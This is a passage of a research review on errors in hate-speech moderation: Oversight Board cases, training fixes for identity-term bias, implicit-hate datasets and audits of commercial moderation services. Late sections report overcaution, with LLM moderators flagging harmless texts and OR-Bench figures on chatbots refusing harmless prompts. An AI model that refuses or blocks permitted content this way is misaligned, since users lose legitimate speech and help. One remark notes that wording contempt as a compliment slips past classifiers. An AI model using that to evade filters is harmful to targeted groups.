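Meta's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) accepts that all five removals were errors. Most were not especially hard to judge. Someone who applies a slur to themselves supplies the context that many short posts lack, and a biography of Udaiya Chamar cannot leave out his name. A moderator who understood Turkish, Greek or Hindi could have decided these cases correctly without knowing anything about the author's identity. Only one of the five posts was in English, and the Oversight Board suspects that such errors are a particular problem in other languages.

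The six cases don't show how common the errors are, because the Board issues this type of short decision only when Meta has already reversed its original decision. To estimate what share of removals are mistaken, researchers would need a random sample of removals, checked by people who know the language and the community. To estimate the false positive rate, they would also need a sample of harmless posts, including ones that nobody flagged.

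Meta has the data for both. In 2024 the Board recommended that Meta publish its internal audits of human reviewers and automated systems in a form that allows comparison across languages or regions. Meta first agreed to share global accuracy figures with the Board in confidence. It then postponed the assessment until its new approach was fully in place, and later reported that it had launched a first version of a new system for measuring accuracy. By June 2026 it had not shared the data. Kaplan's estimate of one or two mistakes in ten removals therefore remains the most useful public figure, but it covers all of Meta's rules together, so the error rate for reclaimed slurs could be very high or ordinary.

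Meta has made more progress on the appeals process. The Board had asked it to let users state in an appeal that their post falls under an exception. Meta has added a way to supply context on Facebook and Instagram, but has not told the Board in which countries and languages. The Board also wants a human to review such appeals first, and Meta is "continuing to assess the feasibility" of this. With these changes, the woman who posted about her "grandmothers" could have explained the word to Meta at the start and would not have needed the Board.

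In March 2026, Meta moved more of its moderation to AI. Platforms defend such moves by saying that AI improves enforcement, and the argument has some merit. A language model can process Turkish and Greek, does not get tired, and can be given the exception for reclaimed slurs in its instructions. But such instructions had mixed results in Chance and Chang's tests. The posts in the Board's six cases all date from 2025, so they cannot show whether the change has reduced or increased mistakes.

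### Hate that stays up

Members of the groups that wrongful flags silence also read the posts that filters leave up. The Brennan Center's *Double Standards in Social Media Content Moderation* argues that platforms fail these groups by heavily scrutinizing what they write and doing too little to protect them from what others write about them.

The Oversight Board's decisions from the first half of 2026 include examples of both kinds of mistake. In February, *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026) overturned Meta's decision to leave up two posts that used emoji to compare Black people to monkeys. The Board's decision on reclaimed slurs, four months later, involved slurs that Meta had removed even though they weren't used as insults. A reviewer who followed a list of banned words too closely would make the same mistakes.

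In the case behind the Oversight Board's decision on account bans, Meta made a more dangerous mistake by failing to promptly review two threats against a journalist. An Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers had twice posted her face with a bullseye over it. She had to complain through people she knew at Meta, and after her first attempt the company removed a sexual insult but missed the threats. Meta had restricted the account ten times before banning it. The Board upheld the ban and pointed out that a user without such contacts would have had no recourse.

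Abuse also silences people. The Board cites surveys in which 30% of women journalists said they censored themselves because of online attacks and 20% had withdrawn from all online interaction. In another survey, more than 40% reported offline harm linked to attacks that began online. Journalists attract more abuse than most people, so these figures don't apply to ordinary users. Still, they are more direct evidence of self-censorship than any that research on wrongful removals has produced so far.

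Groups may also disagree about how much a platform should remove. *Whose Judgments Count?* combined a large set of human ratings with a simulation in which moderation decisions followed the judgements of different mixes of people. When some groups had too little say, they were exposed to more content that they considered toxic. A simulation can't establish how large the effect is on Facebook or anywhere else, but the mechanism applies to any system that learns from human judgements or acts on them, because the system inherits the standards of the people who supplied them. Under Meta's current approach to hateful conduct, those people are increasingly the users who file reports.

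## Reducing false alarms on identity terms

A classifier learns to treat "gay" as a sign of toxicity when its training data has too few harmless comments containing the word. Dixon and colleagues therefore added text from Wikipedia articles, which are rarely toxic. They labelled 1,000 samples to check, and 99.5% were harmless. For each of the worst-affected terms, they added enough text to lower the toxic share of examples containing the term to that of the whole collection, about 9.6%. They balanced short and long texts separately because toxic comments tend to be short.

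By the earlier estimate, "gay" appeared in about 370 toxic comments and 270 harmless ones. Lowering its toxic share to 9.6% would take about 3,200 more harmless texts, more than two-thirds of the 4,620 that the team added for all the terms. As a control, they trained another model with 4,620 random texts from Wikipedia articles.

| Training data | AUC, real comments | AUC, templates | False positive equality difference | False negative equality difference |
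|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.960 | 0.952 | 74.13 | 36.73 |
| Random text added | 0.957 | 0.946 | 77.72 | 36.91 |
| Text with the terms added | 0.959 | 0.960 | 52.94 | 30.73 |

Adding random text did not help, so the improvement came from the identity terms, not the extra data. But much of the bias remained. If these sums cover ten trained copies of each model, a term's false positive rate was still about 11 percentage points from the overall rate, down from 15. This may be because encyclopedia articles don't read like comments, so a model can learn that formal prose about gay people is harmless and still flag "I am a gay man".

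### Weighting the comments already collected

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, balanced the data without adding any text. They made some training comments count for more than others, using the weight

$$w = \frac{Q(y)}{P(y \mid z)}$$

Q(y) is the share of all comments that have the label y (toxic or harmless). P(y | z) is the estimated share with that label among comments with the same identity terms and length (z).

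The word "gay" appears in 868 comments in the full Wikipedia collection, of which 57.4% are toxic. Ignoring length, each toxic comment gets a weight of 0.096/0.574, or 0.17, and each harmless one gets 0.904/0.426, or 2.12. The 498 toxic comments then count as 83 and the 370 harmless ones as 785, so the weighted toxic share is 9.6% and the word by itself no longer predicts toxicity.

On the Wikipedia comments, weighting lowered the false positive equality difference from 7.41 to 4.80, slightly lower than the 5.29 from adding text. Zhang and colleagues report Dixon and colleagues' figures divided by ten, which supports the reading that the originals summed ten copies. On 1.8 million forum comments that Jigsaw released, weighting cut the difference from 3.09 to 0.09 and the share of harmless template sentences flagged from 3.5% to 0.1%. AUC on real comments fell by 0.004 on the Wikipedia data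 and 0.006 on the forum data. The drop was larger on a smaller set of tweets labelled for sexism, from 0.920 to 0.897.

The method assumes that toxicity would be unrelated to the group mentioned if the data were free of prejudice. This is defensible as a goal, but people insult gay people more often than Canadians, and a filter will receive those insults. A classifier that ignores the connection loses useful information, which probably explains the lower AUC. Neither team measured false positive rates on real comments that mention these groups, so their evidence of reduced bias comes entirely from templates.

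### Logit pairing, worked through one sentence

Garg and colleagues left the data alone and changed the loss, the measure of error that training tries to minimise. Their method, counterfactual logit pairing, adds a penalty when a comment x and a version x′ that names another group get different scores:

$$\sum_x J(f(x), y) + \lambda \sum_x |g(x) - g(x')|$$

J is the ordinary loss for a wrong score, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The model converts its raw score, the logit g, into the toxicity score f, which is between 0 and 1. During training, the program picks one random swap for each comment.

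Suppose the training comment "Some people are gay" is labelled harmless and its swap is "Some people are straight". The starting model scored them 0.98 and 0.02. Since g = ln(f/(1 − f)), the logits are 3.89 and −3.89, which differ by 7.78. With λ = 5, the penalty is 5 × 7.78 = 38.9, and the ordinary loss is −ln(1 − 0.98) = 3.9. After training with this λ, the model scored both sentences 0.14. Both logits are then about −1.8, so the penalty is close to zero, and the ordinary loss is −ln(0.86) = 0.15.

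The penalty would also have been zero if both sentences had scored 0.98. The scores come down because of the ordinary loss, which increases when harmless comments score high. The score for the sentence about straight people gets slightly worse, rising from 0.02 to 0.14, but it is still far below any likely threshold.

Garg and colleagues used 35 identity terms in training and held out others to test whether the benefit extended to them. The table shows the average gap between a harmless text's score and its scores when the identity term is swapped for another.

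| Training method | Real comments, listed terms | Templates, listed terms | Real comments, unlisted terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.140 | 0.180 | 0.091 |
| One placeholder for all listed terms | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.090 |
| Swapped copies added to the data | 0.127 | 0.226 | 0.087 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.015 | 0.084 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.076 |

Logit pairing with λ = 5 removed nearly all of the gap for listed terms but only about a sixth of it for unlisted terms. Adding swapped copies slightly reduced the gap on real comments but widened it on templates, so templates alone are a poor test.

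The repair barely changed AUC on the general test set, where all the models scored between 0.962 and 0.964. But few comments in that set contain identity terms, so its AUC hardly reflects how the models handle them. Among toxic comments with identity terms, the λ = 5 model missed 83 that the original had caught, and it caught 20 new ones. Some of the missed comments were attacks only because of the group they named.

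Applying the penalty only to harmless comments did not prevent this. The model was no longer required to score "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" alike, but with λ = 1, the gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029. Training had made the model represent the listed terms in nearly the same way, so it could no longer tell the groups apart in any comment.

*Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (2021) suggests another way to choose swaps. In stereotyped posts, such as one accusing women of lying about rape, naming a different group makes the sentence less likely. A developer could therefore leave such pairs out of the penalty. Garg and colleagues' result suggests that this may not be enough, since the remaining pairs can still merge the terms.

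### Penalising the importance of group names

A gentler approach is to let the model distinguish between groups but stop it from relying on the name alone. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, did this by first estimating how much each word contributes to a verdict:

$$\phi(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[s(x) - s(x \setminus w)\right]$$

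Here s is the raw score for hate minus the raw score for no hate, and x∖w is the text with the word masked. The average is over versions of the text in which a language model has replaced the neighbouring words, so φ measures what the word contributes by itself. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus α times the sum of φ(w)² over a list of group names. If masking "Muslim" lowers the score by 2 on average, its penalty is 4α. The model can still learn that "Muslim" is part of an attack when certain other words surround it.

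They trained BERT on about 24,000 posts from Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech, using a list of 25 words. They tested it on other Gab posts and on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contained the words. They assumed the articles contained no hate speech except in quotations.

| Classifier | *Times* articles flagged | Hateful Gab posts caught | F1 on Gab |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 22.2% | 66.8% | 0.68 |
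| BERT, listed words deleted | 10.2% | 60.1% | 0.63 |
| BERT, weak penalty (α = 0.1) | 16.8% | 69.0% | 0.70 |
| BERT, strong penalty (α = 1) | 9.9% | 69.4% | 0.67 |

The strong penalty reduced wrongful flags on news articles as much as deleting the words did, and the classifier still caught more hate. However, its precision on Gab fell from 70% to 64%, which implies roughly 140 wrongful flags among the Gab test posts, compared with about 110 for plain BERT. A classifier can therefore wrongly flag fewer news articles about Muslims but more social media posts. Kennedy and colleagues say their method improves on plain BERT in both respects, but on Gab only the weak penalty did so, and its F1 gain is small compared with the variation between training runs.

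### Words missing from the list

Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, tested Kennedy and colleagues' method with an incomplete list. They trained classifiers on English tweets labelled for misogyny and removed "woman" and "women" from the list. F1 on real tweets fell from 0.60 to 0.44, and average subgroup AUC on templates fell from 0.78 to 0.69. Both scores were then worse than those of plain BERT with no repair, which had an F1 of 0.70 and a slightly higher AUC of 0.71.

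Their own method needs no list. BERT represents each word as a weighted mixture of the words in the text, and the weights are called attention. If nearly all the weight for "girl" falls on "girl" itself, the rest of the sentence hardly affects how the model represents the word. Entropy measures how widely the weights are spread:

$$H_i = -\sum_j a_{ij} \log a_{ij}$$

where a_ij is the weight that word i gives to word j. Over five words, entropy is 1.61 if every weight is 0.2, and 0.22 if one weight is 0.96 and the others are 0.01. (Attanasio and colleagues first even out the weights, which narrows this range.) They average the entropy over the words in each of BERT's layers, add up the layers, and subtract α times the total from the loss. Training therefore rewards the model for taking in more of the sentence, whichever words it contains.

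The table compares the two penalties on three collections. It reports the average BPSN AUC on templates, where a low value suggests false positives, and F1 for hateful posts on real data.

| Collection | Measure | BERT | Explanation penalty | Attention penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misogyny, English | BPSN AUC | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| | F1 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Misogyny, Italian | BPSN AUC | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
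| | F1 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Hate against several groups, English | BPSN AUC | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| | F1 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

On the English misogyny tweets, the attention penalty clearly did better overall. It corrected errors such as flagging a #metoo post by a woman who said she had been raped. All three Italian classifiers have template AUCs below 0.5, so none ranked the template sentences better than chance. Attanasio and colleagues still present the Italian result as a success too, because the explanation penalty, with its machine-translated list, did worse than the attention penalty.

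The third collection shows that a classifier can have a better AUC and still raise more false alarms. In that collection, 88% of the posts are hateful, so a program that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.94. On the matching templates, half of which are harmless, the published F1 figures imply that the classifier with the attention penalty flagged at least three-quarters of the harmless sentences, while plain BERT flagged at most about 56%. The classifier with the penalty ranked sentences better but gave most of them high scores. Raising the threshold might solve this, but someone would first have to notice the problem.

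Attanasio and colleagues also tried Zhang and colleagues' weights, but the resulting classifiers flagged nearly every real post in all three collections. These collections have only 4,000 to 5,100 training posts, and about half or more of those are hateful. Zhang and colleagues had used larger collections that were mostly harmless. A fix that works on one dataset may need a lot of adjustment before it works on another.

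### Which words a classifier should ignore

In *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, Ramponi and Tonelli (2022) tried to separate words that are valid signs of hate from those that are misleading clues. They used pointwise mutual information (PMI) to find the words most strongly associated with hate on Reddit, Twitter, Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront. Two annotators then sorted the top 200, which included fragments of words.

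| | Spurious clues | Informative clues |
|---|---|---|
| Related to a group | "jews", "women", "muslim", "gay" | slurs, including the n-word with a final "-a" |
| Other words | "people", "country", "RT" (a retweet) | "hate", "kill", "stupid" |

Ramponi and Tonelli knew that the n-word with a final "-a" is a reclaimed slur, but they still counted it as informative rather than spurious because it often appears in hateful posts. A fix that uses only their list of spurious words would therefore do little for people who use reclaimed slurs.

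They trained BERT on each platform's posts after replacing the spurious group words with a mask symbol. During this training, "muslim" never appears in a post labeled hateful, so the model cannot learn to link the two. Unlike Garg and colleagues' placeholder, the mask is used only in training. Each classifier was then tested on posts from its own platform and the other three. The table shows their average results. False positive rates are for harmless posts that contain the spurious group words, and F1 is the average for the hateful and harmless classes.

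| Training text | False positives, same platform | False positives, other platforms | F1, same platform | F1, other platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 17.4% | 23.6% | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Group words deleted | 13.3% | 17.2% | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Group words masked | 9.1% | 11.8% | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Other spurious words masked | 16.5% | 23.2% | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Masking halved the false positive rate on platforms the classifier was not trained on, and lowered F1 by about two points. The false positive rate fell for all twelve combinations of training and test platform. This is the best evidence that a repair can transfer, because the test used real posts from a new platform. The drop in F1 varied, though, and was larger (from 0.70 to 0.63) when a classifier trained on Reddit was tested on Stormfront.

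Ramponi and Tonelli did not test weighting, logit pairing or the two penalties, so their results don't show that masking is better. The results are still a baseline that more complicated methods should have to beat. Masking needs only a list of words, with no new text or change to the loss, but it has the usual weakness that somebody must decide what goes on the list.

### Newer models and commercial products

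All of these repairs change how a classifier is trained, so its developer can make them but a forum that uses the classifier cannot. The operator of a prompted moderator can only change the prompt, for example by adding a rule about reclaimed slurs. The developer of a guard model could balance or weight its training examples. Attanasio and colleagues' penalty can in principle be used with any attention-based model, but they tested it only on BERT.

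Language models can also write the missing training examples. Casula and Tonelli (2025), in *On the Impact of Hate Speech Synthetic Data on Model Fairness*, studied this for targets of hate that existing datasets rarely cover, such as older and disabled people. The effect differed greatly between groups, and simpler ways of adding data sometimes worked better. The study is mainly about groups that classifiers handle badly because the training data has too few examples, so it doesn't show whether generated text would reduce wrongful flags on a word like "gay".

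The papers on these repairs describe experiments and do not report using the repairs in a product. Data balancing has the closest link to a product, because Dixon and colleagues worked at Jigsaw, which makes Perspective. According to Attanasio and colleagues, Jigsaw researchers also added Wikipedia text to the training data for a model they entered in an Italian competition in 2020. By the end of that year, Perspective had improved on neutral mentions of groups. Such a repair could explain the improvement, but so could retraining on other data.

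In a 2025 audit, Hartmann and colleagues found that the five commercial services they tested, including Perspective and OpenAI's moderation endpoint, still flagged too much harmless content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, despite any repairs the companies had made.

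## The trade-off with catching implicit hate

A filter that ignores group names will flag fewer harmless posts about gay people or Muslims. It will probably also miss more implicit hate, which expresses contempt for a group without slurs or profanity, because the group's name may be the only sign that the author is attacking anyone. Garg and colleagues' logit pairing had this drawback, since it made their model miss some toxic comments that the original had caught.

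### When the group's name is the evidence

The invented sentence "My boss is Jewish, so no bonus this year" repeats an old stereotype about Jews and money, while the same sentence with "Canadian" is merely puzzling. A classifier that replaces "Jewish" and "Canadian" with the same placeholder receives identical text in both cases, so it must flag both or pass both, whatever its threshold. If a forum gets 40 posts like the first and 60 like the second, flagging them all produces 60 wrongful flags, and passing them all misses 40 hateful posts.

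Adding a fixed amount to the score for "Jewish" doesn't solve the problem either. Consider four sentences:

| | "so no bonus this year" | "so expect mood swings" |
|---|---|---|
| "My boss is Jewish" | stereotype | no familiar stereotype |
| "My boss is a woman" | no familiar stereotype | stereotype |

Suppose a classifier scores each sentence by adding up a fixed number of points for each of the four phrases it contains. The two stereotypes together use the same phrases as the other two sentences, so both pairs have the same total. The classifier therefore cannot put both stereotypes above a threshold and both of the other sentences below it. To separate them, it has to learn which claims insult which groups.

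### Two collections of implicit hate

Researchers had few examples of implicit hate to train classifiers on, because searches for offensive words mostly find open abuse. For *Latent Hatred* (2021), ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues collected tweets from the most-followed accounts of American hate groups and removed the explicitly hateful ones. Crowdworkers then labelled about 19,000 tweets, with three people judging each one. They labelled about a quarter as implicit hate, though all three agreed on fewer than half of all the tweets.

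The team divided implicit hate into six kinds: complaints that white people are the real victims of racism, incitement to violence, claims that a group is inferior, irony, stereotypes and misinformation, and veiled threats. Their best classifier, a version of BERT, missed 36% of the incitement but only 6% of the threats. In a sample of 100 hateful tweets that it missed, 15 used coded symbols, such as triple brackets around a word to mark Jews. Others depended on an implied link, as in "I like him and he's white". Yet the team's models also wrongly flagged tweets for containing words such as "Jew" and "Black".

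Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *ToxiGen*, attribute both errors to classifiers relying on the group's name. They had GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, write 274,186 statements about 13 groups. They gave it harmless or hateful examples about one group, and it produced more of the same kind. About half the statements for each group came from hateful examples, so the group's name is almost no help in predicting whether a statement is labelled hateful or harmless. About 98% of the statements contain no profanity or slurs.

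For about 14,000 statements, they also steered GPT-3 towards sentences that a classifier would misjudge. Each possible next word w got the score

$$0.5 \log p_{\text{LM}}(w) + 0.5 \log p_{\text{CLF}}(w)$$

where p_LM is the probability that GPT-3 would write the word and p_CLF is the classifier's probability of the wrong verdict if it did. After hateful examples, this favours words that make the sentence look harmless to the classifier. It also made many sentences genuinely milder. In a small check, annotators found 68% of the ordinary statements from hateful examples toxic, but only 40% of the steered ones. The original labels, which simply record the kind of example, are therefore unreliable, and the portion that people have labelled makes a better test.

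### Exchanging errors and reducing both

Lowering a filter's threshold catches more hate but also flags more harmless texts. To reduce both errors, the classifier must get better at ranking hateful texts above harmless ones. ElSherief and colleagues' results include examples of both. Their published figures imply that about 36% of the test tweets were implicit hate, which gives these approximate error rates:

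| Classifier | Implicit hate missed | Harmless tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 39% | 35% |
| Classifier that counts words and phrases | 32% | 24% |
| BERT | 34% | 15% |
| BERT with extra training text | 27% | 20% |

Adding training tweets that had been translated into Russian and back made BERT miss fewer hateful tweets but flag more harmless ones, much as a lower threshold would. F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.70, so a reader who saw only that score would think the classifier had simply improved.

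BERT had lower rates of both errors than Perspective, which changing Perspective's threshold alone could not achieve. But BERT was trained on tweets from the same collection, so its advantage might be smaller on other text. In a better test of real improvement, Hartvigsen and colleagues trained HateBERT further on ToxiGen and evaluated it on human-written text. Its AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.67 on *Latent Hatred* and from 0.47 to 0.66 on DynaHate. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so these gains could reduce both errors. But even with an AUC of 0.67, the model scores a harmless text above a hateful one in about a third of pairs.

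Changing a prompt can have much the same effect as moving the threshold. The extra rule that Chance and Chang gave ShieldGemma lowered its scores for both reclaimed and derogatory slurs. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025), telling a model to take on certain political views made it flag more texts. It caught more hate but also raised more false alarms, though the differences were often only a few percentage points.

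The trade-off is especially severe when hate is rare. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) tested classifiers on tweets in several languages. Among the 0.5% of tweets with the highest hate scores, an average of 38% were offensive but did not attack a protected group. Lowering the threshold to catch more hate added many false positives. The models still ranked hateful tweets near the top, which would help human reviewers decide what to read first.

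### Five commercial services

Hartmann and colleagues' *Lost in Moderation* measured both errors in services that companies sell or give away. Between March and August 2024, the team sent more than five million queries to Perspective and to services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Of the four collections they used, ToxiGen and the Social Bias Inference Corpus contain mostly implicit hate, while Civil Comments and HateXplain contain more explicit hate. The table compares ToxiGen with HateXplain, a collection of short posts.

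| Service | ToxiGen: harmless flagged | ToxiGen: hateful missed | ToxiGen: AUC | HateXplain: harmless flagged | HateXplain: hateful missed | HateXplain: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 1.2% | 75.4% | 0.83 | 42.3% | 20.6% | 0.70 |
| OpenAI | 5.6% | 33.2% | 0.87 | 41.1% | 8.9% | 0.87 |
| Amazon | 7.2% | 51.9% | 0.79 | 44.2% | 20.0% | 0.75 |
| Microsoft | 16.4% | 63.9% | 0.67 | 61.2% | 10.3% | 0.67 |
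| Google | 39.1% | 35.5% | 0.65 | 76.8% | 4.0% | 0.52 |

OpenAI's 33.2% is probably a mistake. The paper also gives its accuracy on ToxiGen as 70.3%, and on a set that is half hateful this would mean missing about 54%. The other four services' figures are consistent. (The audit describes all its datasets as balanced, but the HateXplain figures imply that about 59% of those posts were hateful.)

Every service missed more hate on ToxiGen and flagged more harmless text on HateXplain. Perspective passed nearly all of ToxiGen's harmless statements because it gave low scores to almost everything without rude words, including three-quarters of the hate. ToxiGen is machine-written, but the problem also occurs with text written by people. On the Social Bias Inference Corpus, Perspective missed 55% of the hate and OpenAI's service missed 53.4%.

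### What AUC and accuracy say about thresholds

Perspective had an AUC of 0.83 on ToxiGen but an accuracy of only 61.6%. If the scores of hateful and harmless texts follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.83 allows an accuracy of about 75%, with a quarter of each kind misjudged. Accuracy, unlike AUC, depends on the threshold, so the lower figure suggests that the threshold is badly placed for these texts.

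Whether that would be an improvement depends on how common hateful posts are. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 posts like those in ToxiGen and 5% are hateful.

| | Audit's threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts caught, of 500 | 123 | 375 |
| Harmless posts flagged, of 9,500 | 114 | 2,375 |

Lowering the threshold raises accuracy on a balanced test, but it would also wrongly flag about nine posts for each extra hateful post caught. A site that deletes posts automatically might reasonably keep the higher threshold.

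OpenAI's service had an AUC of 0.87 on both collections, yet it missed far more hate on ToxiGen and wrongly flagged far more text on HateXplain. By the same estimate, a lower threshold for ToxiGen and a higher one for HateXplain could have reduced its errors to about 21% of hateful text and 21% of harmless text on each collection. But a platform receives text like that in both collections mixed together, so an operator with one threshold can't get both results. Hartmann and colleagues ask providers for better guidance on thresholds, which would help a site whose users mostly write one way, but a site with mixed text needs more accurate scores.

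Perspective did much better on Civil Comments, a collection that Jigsaw published. It flagged 3.3% of the harmless comments and missed 20.9% of the toxic ones, with an AUC of 0.97. That matches the figures in Jigsaw's documentation, so a buyer who relied on them would have had little warning of the results on implicit hate.

These figures describe the services as they were in 2024. Since then, Jigsaw has announced Perspective's closure, and OpenAI's moderation endpoint now accepts images and covers two more categories. Amazon and Microsoft did not disclose the dates or versions of their models in 2024, so outsiders may not know when those models change.

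### Swapped names and misleading words

To isolate the effect of group names, Hartmann and colleagues swapped them in Dixon and colleagues' templates and in posts from HateXplain. They subtracted the score of the sentence about a minority from the score of the matching sentence about a dominant group, so a negative result means the sentence with the minority's name got the higher score. In their example, "Being Muslim is fun" averaged 0.42 across the services and "Being Christian is fun" averaged 0.36, a difference of −0.06.

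Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised scores in every service and on both sets of sentences. The average difference was −0.24 for "gay". Terms for Latino people usually scored lower than "white", and there was little sign of bias against Asian people, but the services also missed more of the hate against both groups. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that the training data contains too few examples of such hate. If so, "gay" scores too high and "Latino" too low because the models have learned how often each term appeared in hateful text.

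OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall in the identity-term swaps, but it still missed much of the implicit hate. Treating identity terms alike therefore doesn't ensure that a filter detects what a post implies about the groups they name.

The team also used Shapley values to estimate which words caused the mistakes. A word's Shapley value is how much adding it changes the score, averaged over every order in which the words could be added. Suppose a two-word text scores 0.10 with both words masked, 0.50 with only "gay" visible, 0.05 with only "lucky" visible, and 0.35 with both visible. Adding "gay" raises the score by 0.40 if it comes first and by 0.30 if it comes second, so its value is 0.35. The value of "lucky" is −0.10, the average of −0.05 and −0.15.

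Words such as "gay", "muslim" and "jews" often raised the scores of harmless texts that the services flagged. The services also missed hateful texts in which words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" lowered the score, so a writer can avoid detection by phrasing contempt as a compliment. But the team measured these effects only in misclassified texts. The same words may have helped the services classify many other texts correctly, so making a classifier ignore "gay" could also remove useful evidence.

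Two researchers read about 2,000 of the mistakes. The wrongly flagged texts included neutral mentions of a group, descriptions of hateful events and counter-speech. Implicit hate made up 19% to 28% of the texts each service missed. The researchers also disagreed with some of the labels, thinking that 13% of Perspective's supposed false positives were hateful and that 7% to 12% of the hate each service had supposedly missed was not hate.

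Google's results need particular caution. Its service flagged up to 99% of harmless ToxiGen statements about some groups, with the highest rates for Jewish and disabled people. Yet the swap test did not find the large bias against Muslims that the team had expected from the service's error rates. This may be because Google's categories include topics such as religion, health and finance. The audit used the highest score among the categories the team judged relevant. If those included topics, the audit would count a harmless sentence about Judaism as flagged because it is about religion, and swapping "Muslim" for "Christian" would hardly change the score. The words behind Google's false positives include "tax", "weapon" and "mormon", which fits this explanation.

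### Language models that see too much hate

General-purpose language models can make the opposite error on implicit hate. In *Don't Go To Extremes*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) asked LLaMA 2, Mixtral and GPT-3.5 to judge texts from *Latent Hatred*, the Social Bias Inference Corpus and ToxiGen. They used five kinds of prompt, including a yes-or-no question, a blank to fill with "hateful" or "neutral", and a request for an explanation.

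LLaMA 2 and Mixtral usually had higher recall than precision on the first two collections, so they flagged more texts than were hateful. Zhang and colleagues say that mentions of certain groups and topics caused this. For example, one statement reported, without contempt, that vandals had targeted the home of Black women in Maryland. The imbalance mostly disappeared on ToxiGen, where the harmless statements are less likely to combine a group with a sensitive topic. GPT-3.5 was more balanced and tended slightly towards missing hate.

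A gap between recall and precision can appear even when a model misjudges hateful and harmless texts at the same rate. In *Latent Hatred*, where 36% of the texts are hateful, a model that misjudges 30% of each kind would have a recall of 70% and a precision of 57%. Equal error rates can produce a gap of up to about 14 points on this dataset. Mixtral's gaps there ran from 20 to 50 points, so it was too strict.

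Confidence scores were little help in finding the mistakes. When a correct GPT-3.5 verdict on *Latent Hatred* was paired with a wrong one, the best scoring method gave the correct verdict more confidence only about two-thirds of the time, compared with 96% on ToxiGen. A platform that sent only low-confidence verdicts to human moderators would therefore miss many errors on the harder texts.

Some later models still react to single words. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), LLaVA-7B and Claude 3 Haiku, two older models that can process images, flagged a harmless meme containing the word "Jewish". LLaVA's explanation described a derogatory statement that the meme did not contain. This single example shows that the error can occur, but not how common it is.

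### Whether reasoning avoids the trade-off

A model that reasons about a text before classifying it could, in principle, connect "no bonus" with the stereotype about Jews and leave the sentence about Canadians unflagged. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) reports that such reasoning significantly improves performance on subtle abuse. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, no prompt was clearly best. When asked for an explanation, LLaMA 2 gave fairly balanced results on all three collections, but Mixtral still flagged too much of *Latent Hatred*.

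Results for models trained to reason are also mixed. In Hu's comparison, a version of Llama-3.1-8B that DeepSeek retrained to reason flagged far fewer harmless texts than the original but missed more harmful ones. Reasoning may have helped Llama, but Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size without that training, had error rates close to the retrained Llama's.

Al Hasan and Biswas found a sharper contrast on OR-Bench, a collection of prompts that tests whether chatbots refuse too much.

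| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered with unsafe content |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, trained to reason | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |

Qwen did well on both measures, so a model can have a low rate of one error without a high rate of the other. DeepSeek did not achieve the same balance, even with reasoning. But these rates measure whether chatbots answer requests, and a model that answers a hateful request might still label it as hateful if asked to moderate it.

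Reasoning can also introduce mistakes. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) describes "over-reasoning" as common in language models and proposes a method that corrects some of it. The method still missed a sexist insult in a sentence about promotion at work, and hostility towards a persecuted minority in a sentence with words such as "enjoy". Positive words had caused similar errors in the commercial services.

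Another approach has several models exchange messages about a post. *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (2026) reports that this improved both accuracy and fairness on implicit hate. It also describes most current systems as good at passing harmless text but poor at catching hate, the reverse of what Zhang and colleagues found in LLaMA 2 and Mixtral. Newer systems may flag less harmless text but miss more hate, though differences in the tests could also explain the contrasting results.

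None of these studies reports both error rates for a leading 2026 reasoning model on implicit hate. But the four newer models that Wang and Song tested on HateCheck were accurate enough to show that both errors can fall together. MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 of 173 texts that quoted hate to condemn it (16%), compared with 84% for Perspective in 2020. MiniMax's explanations correctly described the hate as quoted from someone else, but it still flagged the texts because of the quoted words.

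## Reducing false alarms on African American English

Most methods for reducing identity-term bias start from a list of words, such as "gay" and "Muslim". A developer can then mask those words in the training data or penalise a model for scoring them differently. No such list covers African American English (AAE), because its features include grammar and spelling as well as vocabulary. A word list cannot capture the omission of "is", for example.

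The labels are a bigger obstacle. Dixon and colleagues could balance their data with thousands of harmless texts about gay people, but collections of labelled tweets contain very little AAE that annotators labelled harmless. In *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework*, Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021) looked at the tweets that the dialect detector rated at least 60% likely to be AAE. They found that annotators had labelled 98% of these tweets toxic in Davidson's 2017 collection and 84% in Founta's 2018 collection, compared with 80% and 26% of the other tweets.

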